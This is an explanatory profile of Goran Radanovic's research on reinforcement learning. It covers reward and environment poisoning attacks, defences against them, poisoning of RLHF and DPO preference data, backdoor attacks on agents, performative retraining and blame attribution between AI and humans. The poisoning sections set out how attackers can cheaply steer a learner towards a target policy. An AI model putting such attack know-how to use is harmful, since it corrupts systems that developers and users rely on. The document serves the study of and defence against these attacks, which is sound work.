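# Goran Radanovic on reward poisoning, safe reinforcement learning and human–AI collaboration

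## Radanovic's research programme and stated aims

Goran Radanovic (also written Radanović) is a computer scientist who leads the multi-agent systems group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany. The group works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring high reward over time. In textbook RL, one agent usually acts in an environment with no other decision-makers. Radanovic and his co-authors study how other parties change the problem: someone who corrupts the data the agent learns from, a human partner who understands the world differently, or users who adapt to the agent's behaviour. They also study how to divide responsibility when several agents contribute to a bad outcome. Nearly all of this work is joint, often with Debmalya Mandal and with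 Adish Singla of MPI-SWS, and doctoral students are first authors on many of the papers.

### Career and doctoral work

Radanovic studied computer science in Zagreb, then did a doctorate under Boi Faltings at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The thesis, *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information* (Radanovic, 2016), is about getting honest data from people whose honesty nobody can check, and it involves no learning agents. Suppose a city pays residents to send in air-quality readings from cheap sensors. The city has no reading of its own, so it can only base each payment on how a resident's report compares with other residents' reports. A resident who expects the neighbours to report "clean" then has a reason to report "clean" as well, whatever the sensor shows.

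Radanovic proved that if people report only what they observed, no payment rule can in general make honesty each person's strictly best response when everyone else is honest, even if they all share the same beliefs. Asking for one additional report gets around the problem, and so does having many similar things to measure. The last part of the thesis added malicious reporters, along with a few people whom the city already knows to be trustworthy. Radanovic built a reputation system for this setting that limits how much any misreporting strategy can damage the final estimate. Researchers also look for this kind of guarantee in later work on corrupted RL.

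Radanovic next worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard with David Parkes, who had sat on the thesis jury, and moved to MPI-SWS on 16 September 2019, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Goran Radanovic joins MPI-SWS*. Radanovic's research subject changed over these years, according to the publication list on the MPI-SWS website. The list includes a 2017 book with Faltings on game theory for data collection and a 2019 survey of what the public thinks of different definitions of fairness in lending. From 2021 onwards, nearly every title concerns RL or other forms of sequential decision-making.

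### Reinforcement learning through one example

Suppose a language-learning app chooses an exercise for a learner at each session. The *state* is what the app has on record at that moment (words practised, recent mistakes, days since the last session). The *action* is the choice of exercise. Afterwards the app receives a *reward*, a number such as how many new words the learner gets right in a short quiz. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. For example, it might tell the app to revise old words if the learner has been away for a week.

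A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts these pieces into one model. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the learner got there. The value of a policy π from a starting state s is the reward it can expect to collect from then on:

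V(s) = E[ R(s₁,a₁) + γR(s₂,a₂) + γ²R(s₃,a₃) + … ], with s₁ = s.

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The same quantity has a step-by-step form, the Bellman equation. If the policy picks action a in state s, then

V(s) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′. So the value of a state includes the value of wherever it leads. A dull grammar drill can be the right choice today if it puts the learner in a position to pick up words faster next week. The equation also gives a tamperer some leverage, because a change to the reward in one state shifts the value of every state that leads there.

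The app has to learn the rewards and probabilities by trial and error, and some of what it tries will be bad. *Regret* is the total reward lost compared with following the best policy from the start, and keeping it low matters most when the trial and error happens on real people. If the best policy would have taught eight words a session, and the app averaged six over its first hundred sessions, its regret is two hundred words.

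### Tampering during training and afterwards

Suppose a rival company wants the app to assign only easy exercises. It could open fake accounts and submit false quiz results. If hard exercises really teach seven words and easy ones five, lowering the recorded average for hard exercises to four is enough. The app then learns that easy exercises are better, which is correct according to its data. This is a training-time attack, and the policy the rival wants the app to learn is the *target policy*.

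In a test-time attack, the rival could instead leave training alone and corrupt what the finished app observes, so that a beginner looks like an advanced learner and gets the wrong exercise even though the policy is sound. Radanović, Singla and colleagues (2022) organised the field around the division between training-time and test-time attacks in *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, a tutorial at the AI conference IJCAI. Their typical test-time attacker manipulates observations to make performance as bad as possible, while their typical training-time attacker manipulates rewards and transitions to force a chosen policy.

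An attacker does not need access to the victim's data or sensors at test time. Radanović and colleagues' tutorial included a 2020 experiment by Gleave and co-authors, who trained an opponent against a fixed game-playing agent. The opponent needed less than 3% of the training steps the victim had used. The victim won more often when it could not see the opponent's position, which suggests that the opponent had been winning partly by influencing what the victim saw. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a weakness during training and triggers it at test time. In a 2021 study by Wang and co-authors, also in the tutorial, triggering the backdoor cut the victim's winning rate by 17% to 37%, and further training did not fully remove the backdoor.

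If an attacker corrupts a policy's inputs at test time, the policy works as well as before once the attacker stops. An attack during training leaves behind a bad policy, and the developer may have no clean record to compare it with. Much of Radanovic's work on attacks deals with the training-time case, starting with a 2020 paper on environment poisoning, which means tampering with rewards or with how actions lead to new states. The reading list for Saarland University's *Seminar on Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) included that paper and one on defences by Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic. According to the course description, developers need to study optimal attacks to understand security threats to deployed systems.

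### Game theory and the Emmy Noether grant

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Someone trained in it tends to ask who else is making choices in any learning system, what they believe, and how they will respond. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), which Radanovic co-wrote at Harvard with colleagues including Dimitrakakis and Parkes, takes this approach to a self-driving car whose human driver can take over. The car and driver want the same thing, but people give too much weight to rare events, so the driver may grab the wheel when it would be better not to.

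The paper treats this as a leader-follower game in which the car commits to a policy and the driver responds in whatever way looks best under the driver's own, possibly mistaken, model of the road. Dimitrakakis and colleagues proved that if the car plans as though the driver's model were correct, the loss compared with ideal joint behaviour is at most 2γd/(1−γ)². Here γ is the discount factor, and d is the largest gap between the two models' predictions, measured by adding up the absolute differences in the probabilities of the next state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum total reward is 10 and the bound is 180d, so the bound is uninformative once d exceeds about 0.056. Shifting less than three percentage points of probability from one outcome to another is enough to reach that level. The researchers tightened the bound by accounting for how much each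 party's actions influence what happens next. In their simulations, a car that knew the driver's model did much better than one that did not.

A car that plans around its driver's errors also influences what the driver does. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight*, an undated article by the group, describes an AI that changes a human partner's surroundings, for instance by making some actions take more effort, to nudge the human towards a better policy. The group writes that in machine-learning terms this is "nothing else but a form of an adversarial attack". Helping and attacking a person in this way use the same mathematics, but differ in the target policy and in whether the person would agree to it.

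In 2022 the German Research Foundation (DFG) began funding the programme under a broader heading. According to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Goran Radanovic receives Emmy Noether Award*, the money comes from DFG's Emmy Noether scheme for early-career researchers and pays for an independent group for six years. DFG's project description, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, presents RL as promising in high-stakes areas such as transport, education and recommendation systems, but notes that current methods fail to account for the complexities of real settings, including the presence of several agents. It lists two properties that a trustworthy system should have, *robustness* (the ability to deal with adversaries and uncertainty) and *accountability* (the ability to give an account of one's behaviour).

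The project pursues both properties in the learning agent itself and in the system around it. In the language app, a robust agent would still learn a good policy when some of the quiz scores are fake. A robust system would add a channel for trusted information, such as scores that teachers have checked, a role similar to that of the trusted reporters in the thesis. An accountable agent could explain why it chose an exercise. An accountable system could show, after a failed exam, how much of the failure was due to the app and how much to the teacher who kept overriding it. Here too the tools come partly from game theory. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) drew on cooperative game theory, which studies, among other things, how to divide what a group has produced together, and applied it to dividing blame.

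DFG describes the agenda as theoretical and algorithmic, and as providing "foundational steps". The agenda includes no commitment to produce a system ready for use in schools or on roads.

Radanovic gave a more recent statement of his aims in a June 2025 talk at RPTU, a German technical university. The abstract of *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Environments* (Radanovic, 2025) lists performative feedback loops, feedback that is prone to corruption, and the need for accountability and justifiability. A performative loop arises when deploying a policy changes the environment it was trained for. For example, learners who notice that the app rewards short sessions start to keep their sessions short, so earlier data no longer describes them. Performative loops were not among the headline aims of the grant. The talk closed by relating these themes to the group's ongoing research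 on RL for large language models, which has since extended to language-model agents.

### Two senses of "safe"

"Trustworthy" appears more often than "safe" in these documents. Where the work concerns safety, it is mostly safety from manipulation, meaning that the agent should learn a good policy even when someone has interfered with its data, environment or partners. Of the seven papers dated 2025 on the list at MPI-SWS, three deal with corrupted or poisoned training data and a fourth with prompts that draw harmful behaviour out of language models. No title on the list is about learning under safety constraints.

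That last topic is what many RL researchers mean by "safe RL". The agent usually receives a cost signal alongside the reward and must collect as much reward as it can while keeping the expected cost under a fixed limit. The language app, for example, might have to teach as many words as possible while causing no more than one learner in fifty to give up. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a current example from another group, offers a training objective and algorithms for constrained control in simulation. Its expected uses are safe-RL benchmarks and the control of simulated muscles and skeletons. According to its impact statement, real physical systems would need further validation and additional conservative safety mechanisms.

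Neither property guarantees the other. An app that respects the limit on frustrated learners can still be poisoned, and if the attacker can falsify the record of who gave up, the app can exceed the limit while appearing to respect it. A perfectly robust app recovers the best policy for the true reward, but if that reward counts words and ignores frustration, the app will learn to frustrate people. Results on robustness therefore use the uncorrupted reward as the standard and leave open whether it is a good one.

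### Public statements

On the homepage, Radanović describes a general interest in "systems with intelligent and self-interested agents" and lists incentive design, human-AI collaboration, fairness and, more recently, robust and accountable decision-making. The 2019 announcement of Radanović's move to MPI-SWS also named "value-aligned artificial intelligence".

Radanovic's group comes closest to stating a view on AI's place in society in its research spotlight, published by Saarland Informatics Campus. The group writes that some people have imagined a "romanticized version of AI" out of twentieth-century films, whereas successful AI has often been closer to the vision of J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 predicted a partnership between people and computers. The text is written in the group's name and cites nothing after 2020, so it is weak evidence of Radanovic's own views today. In the 2022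 tutorial, Radanovic and colleagues called trustworthy decision-making the "next grand challenge" for RL, after its algorithmic foundations and the push to make it work at scale. Radanovic also co-wrote, with 21 others, a 2021 manifesto on diversity in news recommendation, which came out of a workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Searches found no public statement by Radanovic on AI takeover, pausing AI development or AI regulation.

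## Theorems on poisoning attacks and defences

Radanovic's theoretical work on attacks starts by asking how much an attacker must change an environment before a learner prefers the attacker's policy to the best one. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, answered this for MDPs small enough to write out state by state. Their attacker knows the true rewards and transition probabilities exactly but does not know which learning algorithm the victim runs. It assumes only that the victim looks for the policy that earns the most reward in the environment it sees. The attack succeeds if the target policy's average reward per step in the tampered environment exceeds every other policy's by at least ε. The attacker tries to change as little as possible, because small changes are harder to detect.

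In a one-state example, an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 0.4. An attacker wants the agent to choose B, and so must make B's reward exceed A's by ε = 0.1. The attacker can lower A's reward by 0.7, to 0.3, or split the change by raising B's reward to 0.75 and lowering A's to 0.65, so that each reward changes by only 0.35.

### Attacks on rewards and transitions

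With 20 states and 4 actions there are about a trillion policies, and the target policy has to outperform all the others. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check the 60 policies that differ from the target in a single state. A policy that differs from the target in many states can do better only if at least one of those changes is an improvement by itself. The proof also covers the case where the target must outperform the others by the margin ε.

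This makes the reward attack easy to compute. It becomes a convex optimisation problem with linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly, and it always has a solution. The cost depends on how far behind the target policy starts. For each state s and each unwanted action a, define

χ(s,a) = max{ 0, (ρ′ − ρ + ε) / μ′(s) },

where ρ is the target policy's true average reward, ρ′ is the average reward of the policy that switches to a in state s, and μ′(s) is the share of time that this second policy spends in s. The division matters when visits are rare. If the policy is in s only 1% of the time, cutting the reward there by 1 lowers its average by just 0.01. The cost of the cheapest attack then satisfies

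(α/2) · max χ ≤ cost ≤ ‖χ‖,

where ‖χ‖ adds up the entries of χ in the same way as the attacker adds up changes. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the possible next states overlap whatever the agent does. In the one-state example α = 1 and χ = 0.7, so the bounds are 0.35 and 0.7. If the attacker counts only the largest single change, these are the costs of the two attacks above. If α is close to 0, the lower bound is close to 0 too and gives the defender little comfort.

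Transitions are harder to exploit. The attacker can make an unwanted action lead to a bad state, but this also changes how often each policy visits every other state, and the optimisation problem is no longer convex. Sometimes it has no solution. With only one state, the attacker can't send the agent elsewhere, and if all rewards lie within ε of each other, no change to the transitions can create a gap of ε. Rakhsha and colleagues gave a sufficient condition for success, based on an attack that diverts the agent towards its worst state whenever it takes an unwanted action. The condition is roughly that the loss of future reward outweighs the action's immediate gain.

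They tried both kinds of attack on a chain of four states in which the agent moves left or right, but one move in ten lands it in a random state. The target policy was to always move right. Reward attacks worked at every margin ε between 0 and 1, though larger margins required larger changes to the rewards, while transition attacks became infeasible above ε = 0.85. On a 100-state version, the general transition attack took about 157 seconds to compute, and the reward attack less than one second.

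*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), a longer journal version, lets the attacker change both transitions and rewards. The attack behind its new cost bound steers each unwanted action away from the most valuable next states for as long as this adds less to the attack's cost than cutting the action's reward, then cuts the reward by whatever is still needed. The paper also covers learners that discount later rewards, such as the classic Q-learning algorithm.

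### Why a good learner follows the attacker

So far the agent has computed its policy once, from a model the attacker had already altered. An online learner instead adjusts its policy as it acts and gets feedback, and the attacker alters that feedback step by step. The attacker benefits here if the learner is good. If the altered feedback comes from an environment where the target policy is best by ε, every departure from the target is an inferior choice, and a learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps makes such choices on a shrinking share of them.

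In the one-state example, the expected number of times the learner plays A is at most its regret divided by ε. If its regret after T steps is √T, then after a million steps its regret is 1,000 and it has played A at most 10,000 times in expectation. An attacker who lowers only A's reward changes it by 0.7 each time the learner plays A and changes nothing when the learner plays B. The expected total change is at most 7,000, or 0.007 per step, and this average keeps falling as T grows. The split attack changes the reward by 0.35 on every step, whichever action the learner takes, for a total of 350,000.

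Rakhsha and colleagues recommend that an attacker facing an online learner leave the rewards and transitions of target actions unchanged. In their simulations with UCRL, a standard low-regret algorithm, attacks that followed this restriction forced the learner into the target policy, and the average size of the attacker's changes shrank toward zero. In attacks without the restriction, that average stayed steady.

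### A defence that works backwards from the attack

An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible leaves a pattern in the data, which Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) use to build a defence in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the attacker makes the smallest possible change in Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. In the example, the attacker therefore chooses the split attack, which has a distance of about 0.49, over lowering only A, which has a distance of 0.7. The defender then sees a reward of 0.75 for B and 0.65 for A.

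Suppose the defender knows that ε = 0.1. The observed gap is exactly 0.1, which is where an attacker would have stopped. The true rewards must then be A = 0.65 + x and B = 0.75 − x for some x ≥ 0, with x = 0 if nobody changed anything. The defender looks for the policy with the best worst case over all these possibilities. Playing A with probability p earns

0.75 − 0.1p + x(2p − 1).

If p is below one half, a large x can make this arbitrarily bad. If p is at least one half, the worst case is x = 0, and it gets worse as p rises. So the defender plays both actions equally often, which guarantees 0.7 whatever x is. The true average is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, compared with 0.4 for an undefended agent that plays B.

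With more states, the defender solves a linear program of the same kind. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones, so the defender can calculate a guaranteed minimum without knowing the true rewards. They also bounded the policy's loss relative to the best policy. When actions do not affect which state comes next, and the defence policy scores almost as well as the target policy on the poisoned rewards, the bound is about half the loss of an undefended agent. In the example, the loss falls from 0.6 to 0.3, which equals the bound. When actions strongly affect the next state, the condition behind this result can fail. The defence then does worse than the attacker's target policy under some true rewards that are consistent with everything the defender sees.

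In a simulation on the four-state chain, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defence 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. The defence relies on finding gaps of exactly ε, which random noise added after the attack can hide. It also relies on knowing how the attacker measures cost. If the attacker lowers only A's reward, which works better against an online learner, A's reward becomes 0.3 and B's stays at 0.4. The gap is again exactly 0.1, so the defender notices nothing odd and considers true rewards of 0.3 + x for A and 0.4 − x for B, which do not include the actual pair, 1 and 0.4. Equal play happens to earn 0.7 in this case too, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

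A defender who does not know ε has to guess an upper limit for it. If the rewards were poisoned, guessing too high does no harm, because the defender can read the true margin off the smallest gap in the data, but a guess that is too low gives no protection. With a limit of 0.05, for example, the defender takes a gap of 0.1 as a sign that the data are clean, plays B and earns 0.4. If the data are clean, however, a cautious defender loses 0.05 per step by mixing in the worse action. The defender cannot tell from the rewards alone whether they were poisoned.

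The attacker can also exploit the guess. If the limit is 0.2, the attacker can move each reward by 0.45 instead of 0.35, which opens a gap of 0.3, and the defender again concludes that nothing is wrong. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) turns this into a repeated game. Each of the T rounds has new true rewards, and the attacker picks a margin while the defender picks a guess. The attacker sees the true rewards, has no budget limit and learns from the defender's past behaviour. The defender learns only how well its policy did under the true rewards.

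Even so, a defender that uses Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing among options with limited feedback, loses only on the order of √T compared with the best single guess in hindsight. No defender can improve on that rate if the true rewards can change arbitrarily. Defenders that ignore the poisoned rewards, or do not know the form of the attack, can lose an amount proportional to T. These results compare the defender with the best *defence*, so in the one-state example the defender would approach 0.7, not 1. They also require an uncorrupted score after every round, which in the language app would mean quiz results that a teacher has checked.

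### How mild are the "mild conditions"?

According to the 2020 paper's abstract, an attacker can "easily succeed" in teaching any target policy "under mild conditions". The theorem supports this for reward attacks, but it lets the attacker change each reward separately and by any amount. Zhang, Ma and colleagues limited the size of each change in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and found a threshold below which no attack can work. In the one-state example, an attacker who can only change each reward by less than 0.3 can never make B look better than A.

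The more interesting assumption is that the attacker can change each reward separately. A learner with a huge number of states cannot keep a separate entry for each one, so it describes states and actions by shared features. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, studied *linear MDPs*, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of such features. They define ε* as the largest margin by which an attacker can make the target action look best in every state the target policy visits, without altering the reward for target actions and while keeping the reward parameters within a fixed size. The target policy is attackable at a total cost that grows more slowly than T if and only if ε* > 0.

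In the one-state example, the sign of ε* depends on the features. If A and B have separate features, the attacker can lower A's reward without touching B's, and ε* is positive. Suppose instead that they share one feature, worth 1 for A and 0.4 for B, so that the learner estimates a single number θ and predicts rewards of θ and 0.4θ. If the true θ is 1, keeping B's reward at 0.4 forces the estimate to stay at 1, so A stays ahead by 0.6 and ε* = −0.6. The attacker could still make the learner estimate θ as −1, which would put B ahead of A, but would have to falsify B's reward by 0.8 every time the learner plays B. The total falsification would then grow in proportion to T, even though the learner has no defence.

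So the 2020 claim holds for reward attacks in its own setting, but not in general. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also weakened the assumption that the attacker knows the environment. Under some further conditions, an attacker who has to estimate the environment can succeed with an attack cost of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

The researchers tested the criterion on three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged running robot, after training a network to find a linear description of each. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases that the criterion classed as vulnerable, and failed in 88% to 95% of those it classed as robust. However, the same task could fall into either class depending on which description the network learned. The criterion assesses the robustness of the description, which the researchers caution may not carry over to the underlying task. A developer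 therefore could not use the test to declare a robot safe from poisoning.

### Corrupted preference data

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of two answers. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked how many fake comparisons an attacker must add to produce a target policy. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers the first answer with probability 1/(1+e^(−z)), where z is the first answer's reward minus the second's. If answers A and B have rewards of 1 and 0.4, raters choose A about 65% of the time. If 65 of 100 honest comparisons favour A and an attacker adds 37 fake votes for B, a simple learner estimates that B's reward is 0.1 higher than A's. With 1,000 honest comparisons, the attacker needs about ten times as many fake votes.

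The paper covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains a policy to score well on it, usually with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training. DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. Nika and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in fixed features and that policies have a similarly simple form. Their attacker knows the whole set-up and can write pairs of answers whose features differ in any way the attack requires.

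For RLHF with the penalty, when each comparison concerns a single answer, the attacker needs at most about

3.6 (λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖)

fake comparisons. Here n is the number of honest ones, ω is the set of reward parameters that yields the target policy, and λ is the strength of a term that keeps the fitted parameters small. With ‖ω‖ = 1, this is more than seven fake comparisons for every honest one. The theorem proves that the attack is possible, but it is no evidence that a handful of malicious raters would be enough.

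For DPO there is also a lower bound of roughly 3.6λd² − n, where n is the number of honest comparisons and d is the distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies, minus a small tolerance. Nika and colleagues conclude that the further the target is from the reference, the better DPO resists poisoning compared with RLHF. But with λ = 1 and d = 10, the bound drops to zero at about 360 honest comparisons, which is a tiny dataset. They acknowledge this problem and reply that in practice an attacker's target often differs greatly from the reference. The bound also disappears as λ goes to zero, so it depends on how strongly the developer ties the parameters to the reference model.

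In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) studied defences in a setting with several agents, each with its own preferences. An attacker inspects the dataset and changes a fraction f of it at will. The learner then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Its error is the sum of what each agent could still gain by deviating alone.

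If the honest data cover every direction in the feature space, the error due to corruption grows almost in proportion to f. If they cover only an equilibrium and each agent's solo deviations from it, the error grows with √f. At 1% corruption, these rates give 0.01 and 0.1 before multiplying by constants. The constants are large. The full theorem for the first case includes a factor that grows exponentially with episode length and is about 22,000 for ten steps, so the bound is too loose to be useful at 1% corruption. Both algorithms are also impractical to run because they compare every possible joint policy. A third algorithm achieves the √f rate in far less time by finding a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate through a shared signal.

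This attacker acts once, before training begins. Park, Fazel and Dvijotham point out in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that research on certified defences has mostly assumed the same, but that attackers can watch and adapt when a developer keeps training on user feedback.

### What the proofs cannot show about large models

The linear theorems assume that the features are fixed and training changes only their weights, so the proofs do not transfer to models that learn their own features. A large language model learns its features partly from the poisoned data, so the attacker may be able to change them as well as the weights. Nika and colleagues kept to linear rewards in the multi-agent paper partly because they knew of no corruption-robust way to fit preferences with richer models. The theorems on preference attacks also assume that training finds the exact optimum of its objective,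 which nobody can check for a large network.

The attacker in these proofs knows the victim's data and training objective in full, which few real outsiders do. But this attacker also has a harder goal, which is to control the entire policy. Someone who only wants a chatbot to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase might need far fewer poisoned examples, and a lower bound on the poisoning needed to impose a whole policy does not rule that out. Researchers have to measure how much poisoned data a particular model can tolerate.

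Some large models also learn from rewards in their input, without any change to their weights. An attacker can corrupt those rewards after training has finished. None of the theorems above covers this case, but *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses it with a training method.

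## Models of collaboration and responsibility, tested in simulators and on patient records

An attacker changes a learning system's environment on purpose, but people who work alongside the system also change that environment as they get used to it. A driver with a new autopilot may take over too often in the first month and too rarely in the second, so an autopilot policy that suited the first month can be wrong for the second.

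### Learning alongside a partner who is also changing

Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, modelled an AI and a partner who share one reward over T episodes. The AI knows how the environment works, but it commits to a policy for each episode and sees the partner's policy only afterwards. Their only assumption about how the partner learns is that the partner's policy changes by at most about T^(−α) from one episode to the next, so a larger α means slower change.

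The AI learns only from recent episodes, because older ones describe habits the partner has since dropped. It also averages over windows of different lengths so that its own policy shifts gradually, since a person might react badly to sudden changes. Its regret, measured against the best single policy for the partner's actual sequence of policies, is at most of order

T^max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4).

With 10,000 episodes and α = 1/2, the partner can shift by about 0.01 per episode, the AI looks back about 14 episodes, and regret is of order 1,400, or 0.14 per episode. These figures ignore constants, which can be very large. The bound grows with the sixth power of the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering.

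Some limit on how fast the partner changes is necessary. If the partner can change by a fixed amount every episode (α = 0), an efficient algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T would also solve a version of a problem that computer scientists widely believe is intractable. That problem is to work out which hidden subset of bits determines whether a label is odd or even when some labels are wrong. The proof uses a worst-case partner with as much influence as possible over what happens next, so it does not rule out learning with a person who changes quickly but predictably.

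Low regret does not guarantee good teamwork, because the partner might have behaved better if the AI had acted differently. Radanovic and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how much damage a poor partner can do while the AI plays its part in the best joint plan. Under this assumption, the pair's reward approaches at least a fixed fraction of the best possible. The paper is purely theoretical.

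### Retraining in an environment that responds

When an app has a million learners rather than one partner, its developers will usually just retrain it on fresh data from time to time. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) studied where such retraining leads. In their model, the rewards and transition probabilities of the environment depend on the deployed policy π. V(π′, π) is the value of running policy π′ in the environment that π produces. A policy π is *performatively stable* if no π′ makes V(π′, π) higher than V(π, π), so that retraining would leave π unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it maximises V(π, π), the value of a policy in the environment it produces.

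A one-state example from the paper shows that the two can differ. In terms of the language app, let θ be the share of exercises that are drills, with the rest being games. A drill earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and a game earns 0.5 + 0.2θ, perhaps because drills are tiring but make the games more productive. Games earn more than drills whenever the app sets any drills, so retraining cuts the drills to zero and the app earns 0.5. With a quarter drills it would earn 0.525, but that policy is not stable because games earn 0.55 in the environment it produces. Retraining would drop the drills to get 0.55 from every exercise, and the reward for games would then fall to 0.5.

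Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the learner pays a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty's strength λ must exceed

12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p measure how sharply rewards and transitions respond to the policy. With ten states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and fixed transitions, λ must exceed about 76,000. If each state has two actions, the penalty then comes to at least 190,000, while the total reward is at most 10 if no single reward exceeds 1. The theorem's learner would practically ignore the reward.

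Retraining worked under milder conditions in simulation. The researchers used a gridworld, a small map of squares, in which followers could overrule the learner's moves. With λ = 1, retraining settled down when the followers responded gradually, but not when their response was close to all-or-nothing. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) later extended the convergence result to environments with an unlimited number of states, using bounds that depend on the number of features.

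Two later papers address the main weaknesses of this approach. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first polynomial-time method that reaches the optimal policy rather than just a stable one. It deploys slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and moves towards those that earn more reward. In the app, trying 10% and 20% drills would give average rewards of 0.516 and 0.524, so the method would move towards more drills. The proof again needs a penalty strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. The number of trial deployments needed grows roughly as 1/error⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. These trials are easy to run in a simulator, but each one in a real app means changing what learners get and waiting for them to adapt.

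*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption of a smooth response by letting the learner draw a policy at random for each episode. The resulting mixture of policies always approaches *local* stability, meaning roughly that no small adjustment would help if the environments stayed as they are. *Global* stability, where no alternative policy would help, can be unattainable.

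Mandal's counterexample is a chain of steps, each with a safe action and a risky one. The environment sets which action is safe for the whole episode, always to the disadvantage of the policy in use. With two steps and a risky action that fails half the time, a learner that picks almost evenly at random at each step survives both with probability (3/4)², or about 56%. If each action is the safe one half the time, a learner that always picks the same action would survive 62.5% of the time, because it would be either right twice or wrong twice. Changing the choice at only one step does not improve survival.

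### When either could have prevented the harm

Assigning responsibility runs into the same difficulty, because the effect of one decision can depend on another. Suppose an AI recommends a drug to which a patient has a recorded allergy, the clinician approves it without checking the record, and the patient dies. The patient would have lived if either the AI or the clinician had acted correctly, so holding each responsible for the whole loss would count one death twice.

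In another case, a patient needs two treatments at once, one controlled by the AI and one by the clinician, and gets neither. One treatment alone would not have helped, so under the test neither the AI nor the clinician is responsible.

In the 2021 paper on blame attribution, Triantafyllou and colleagues call this test *marginal contribution* and compare it with methods from cooperative game theory. The best known of these, the *Shapley value*, is the average improvement from correcting an agent's behaviour, taken over every order in which the agents can be corrected one at a time. In both hospital cases, it assigns each party half the blame.

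But the Shapley value can assign less blame for a worse decision. Suppose the best joint treatment plan is worth 10 points to the patient, but the AI is faulty. If the clinician carries out the human half of the plan anyway, the patient gets 2 points. If the clinician works around the AI, the patient gets 5, whatever the AI does. Working around the AI is better for the patient, yet it raises the clinician's Shapley blame from 1.5 to 2.5. This happens because correcting the AI alone would recover the lost points only if the clinician had followed the plan.

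The researchers proved that no method can avoid this while also meeting three other reasonable demands: that the shares add up to the whole loss, that equal contributors get equal blame, and that agents who made no difference get none. They proposed a compromise, *average participation*. It divides the improvement each possible group of agents could have made together equally among the members who matter, then averages over the groups. The total blame it assigns is never more than the total loss, but is often much less. The table shows the results of applying the three methods to the hospital examples.

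| Method | Either could have prevented the death | Both had to act | Clinician's blame, ideal plan (2 points) | Clinician's blame, working around the AI (5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 each | 0 each | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average participation | 0.5 each | 0.17 each | 2.33 | 0.83 |

Simulations with up to four agents showed the same trade-offs. In simulations where investigators did not know exactly how the agents behaved, working from a best guess typically assigned an agent too much blame. The researchers' alternative gives each agent the least blame consistent with the evidence, following the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better to let ten guilty people go than to punish one innocent person. This method never assigns too much blame, but it assigns less in total when investigators know less.

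### From policies to a single episode

These scores rate policies by their expected results, but after a patient dies, a hospital wants to know what happened in that one case. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, turned to *actual causality*, the study of which events caused a particular outcome. In a standard puzzle from this literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise. Formal definitions identify Suzy's throw as a cause by holding some facts fixed, such as that Billy's rock never touched the bottle.

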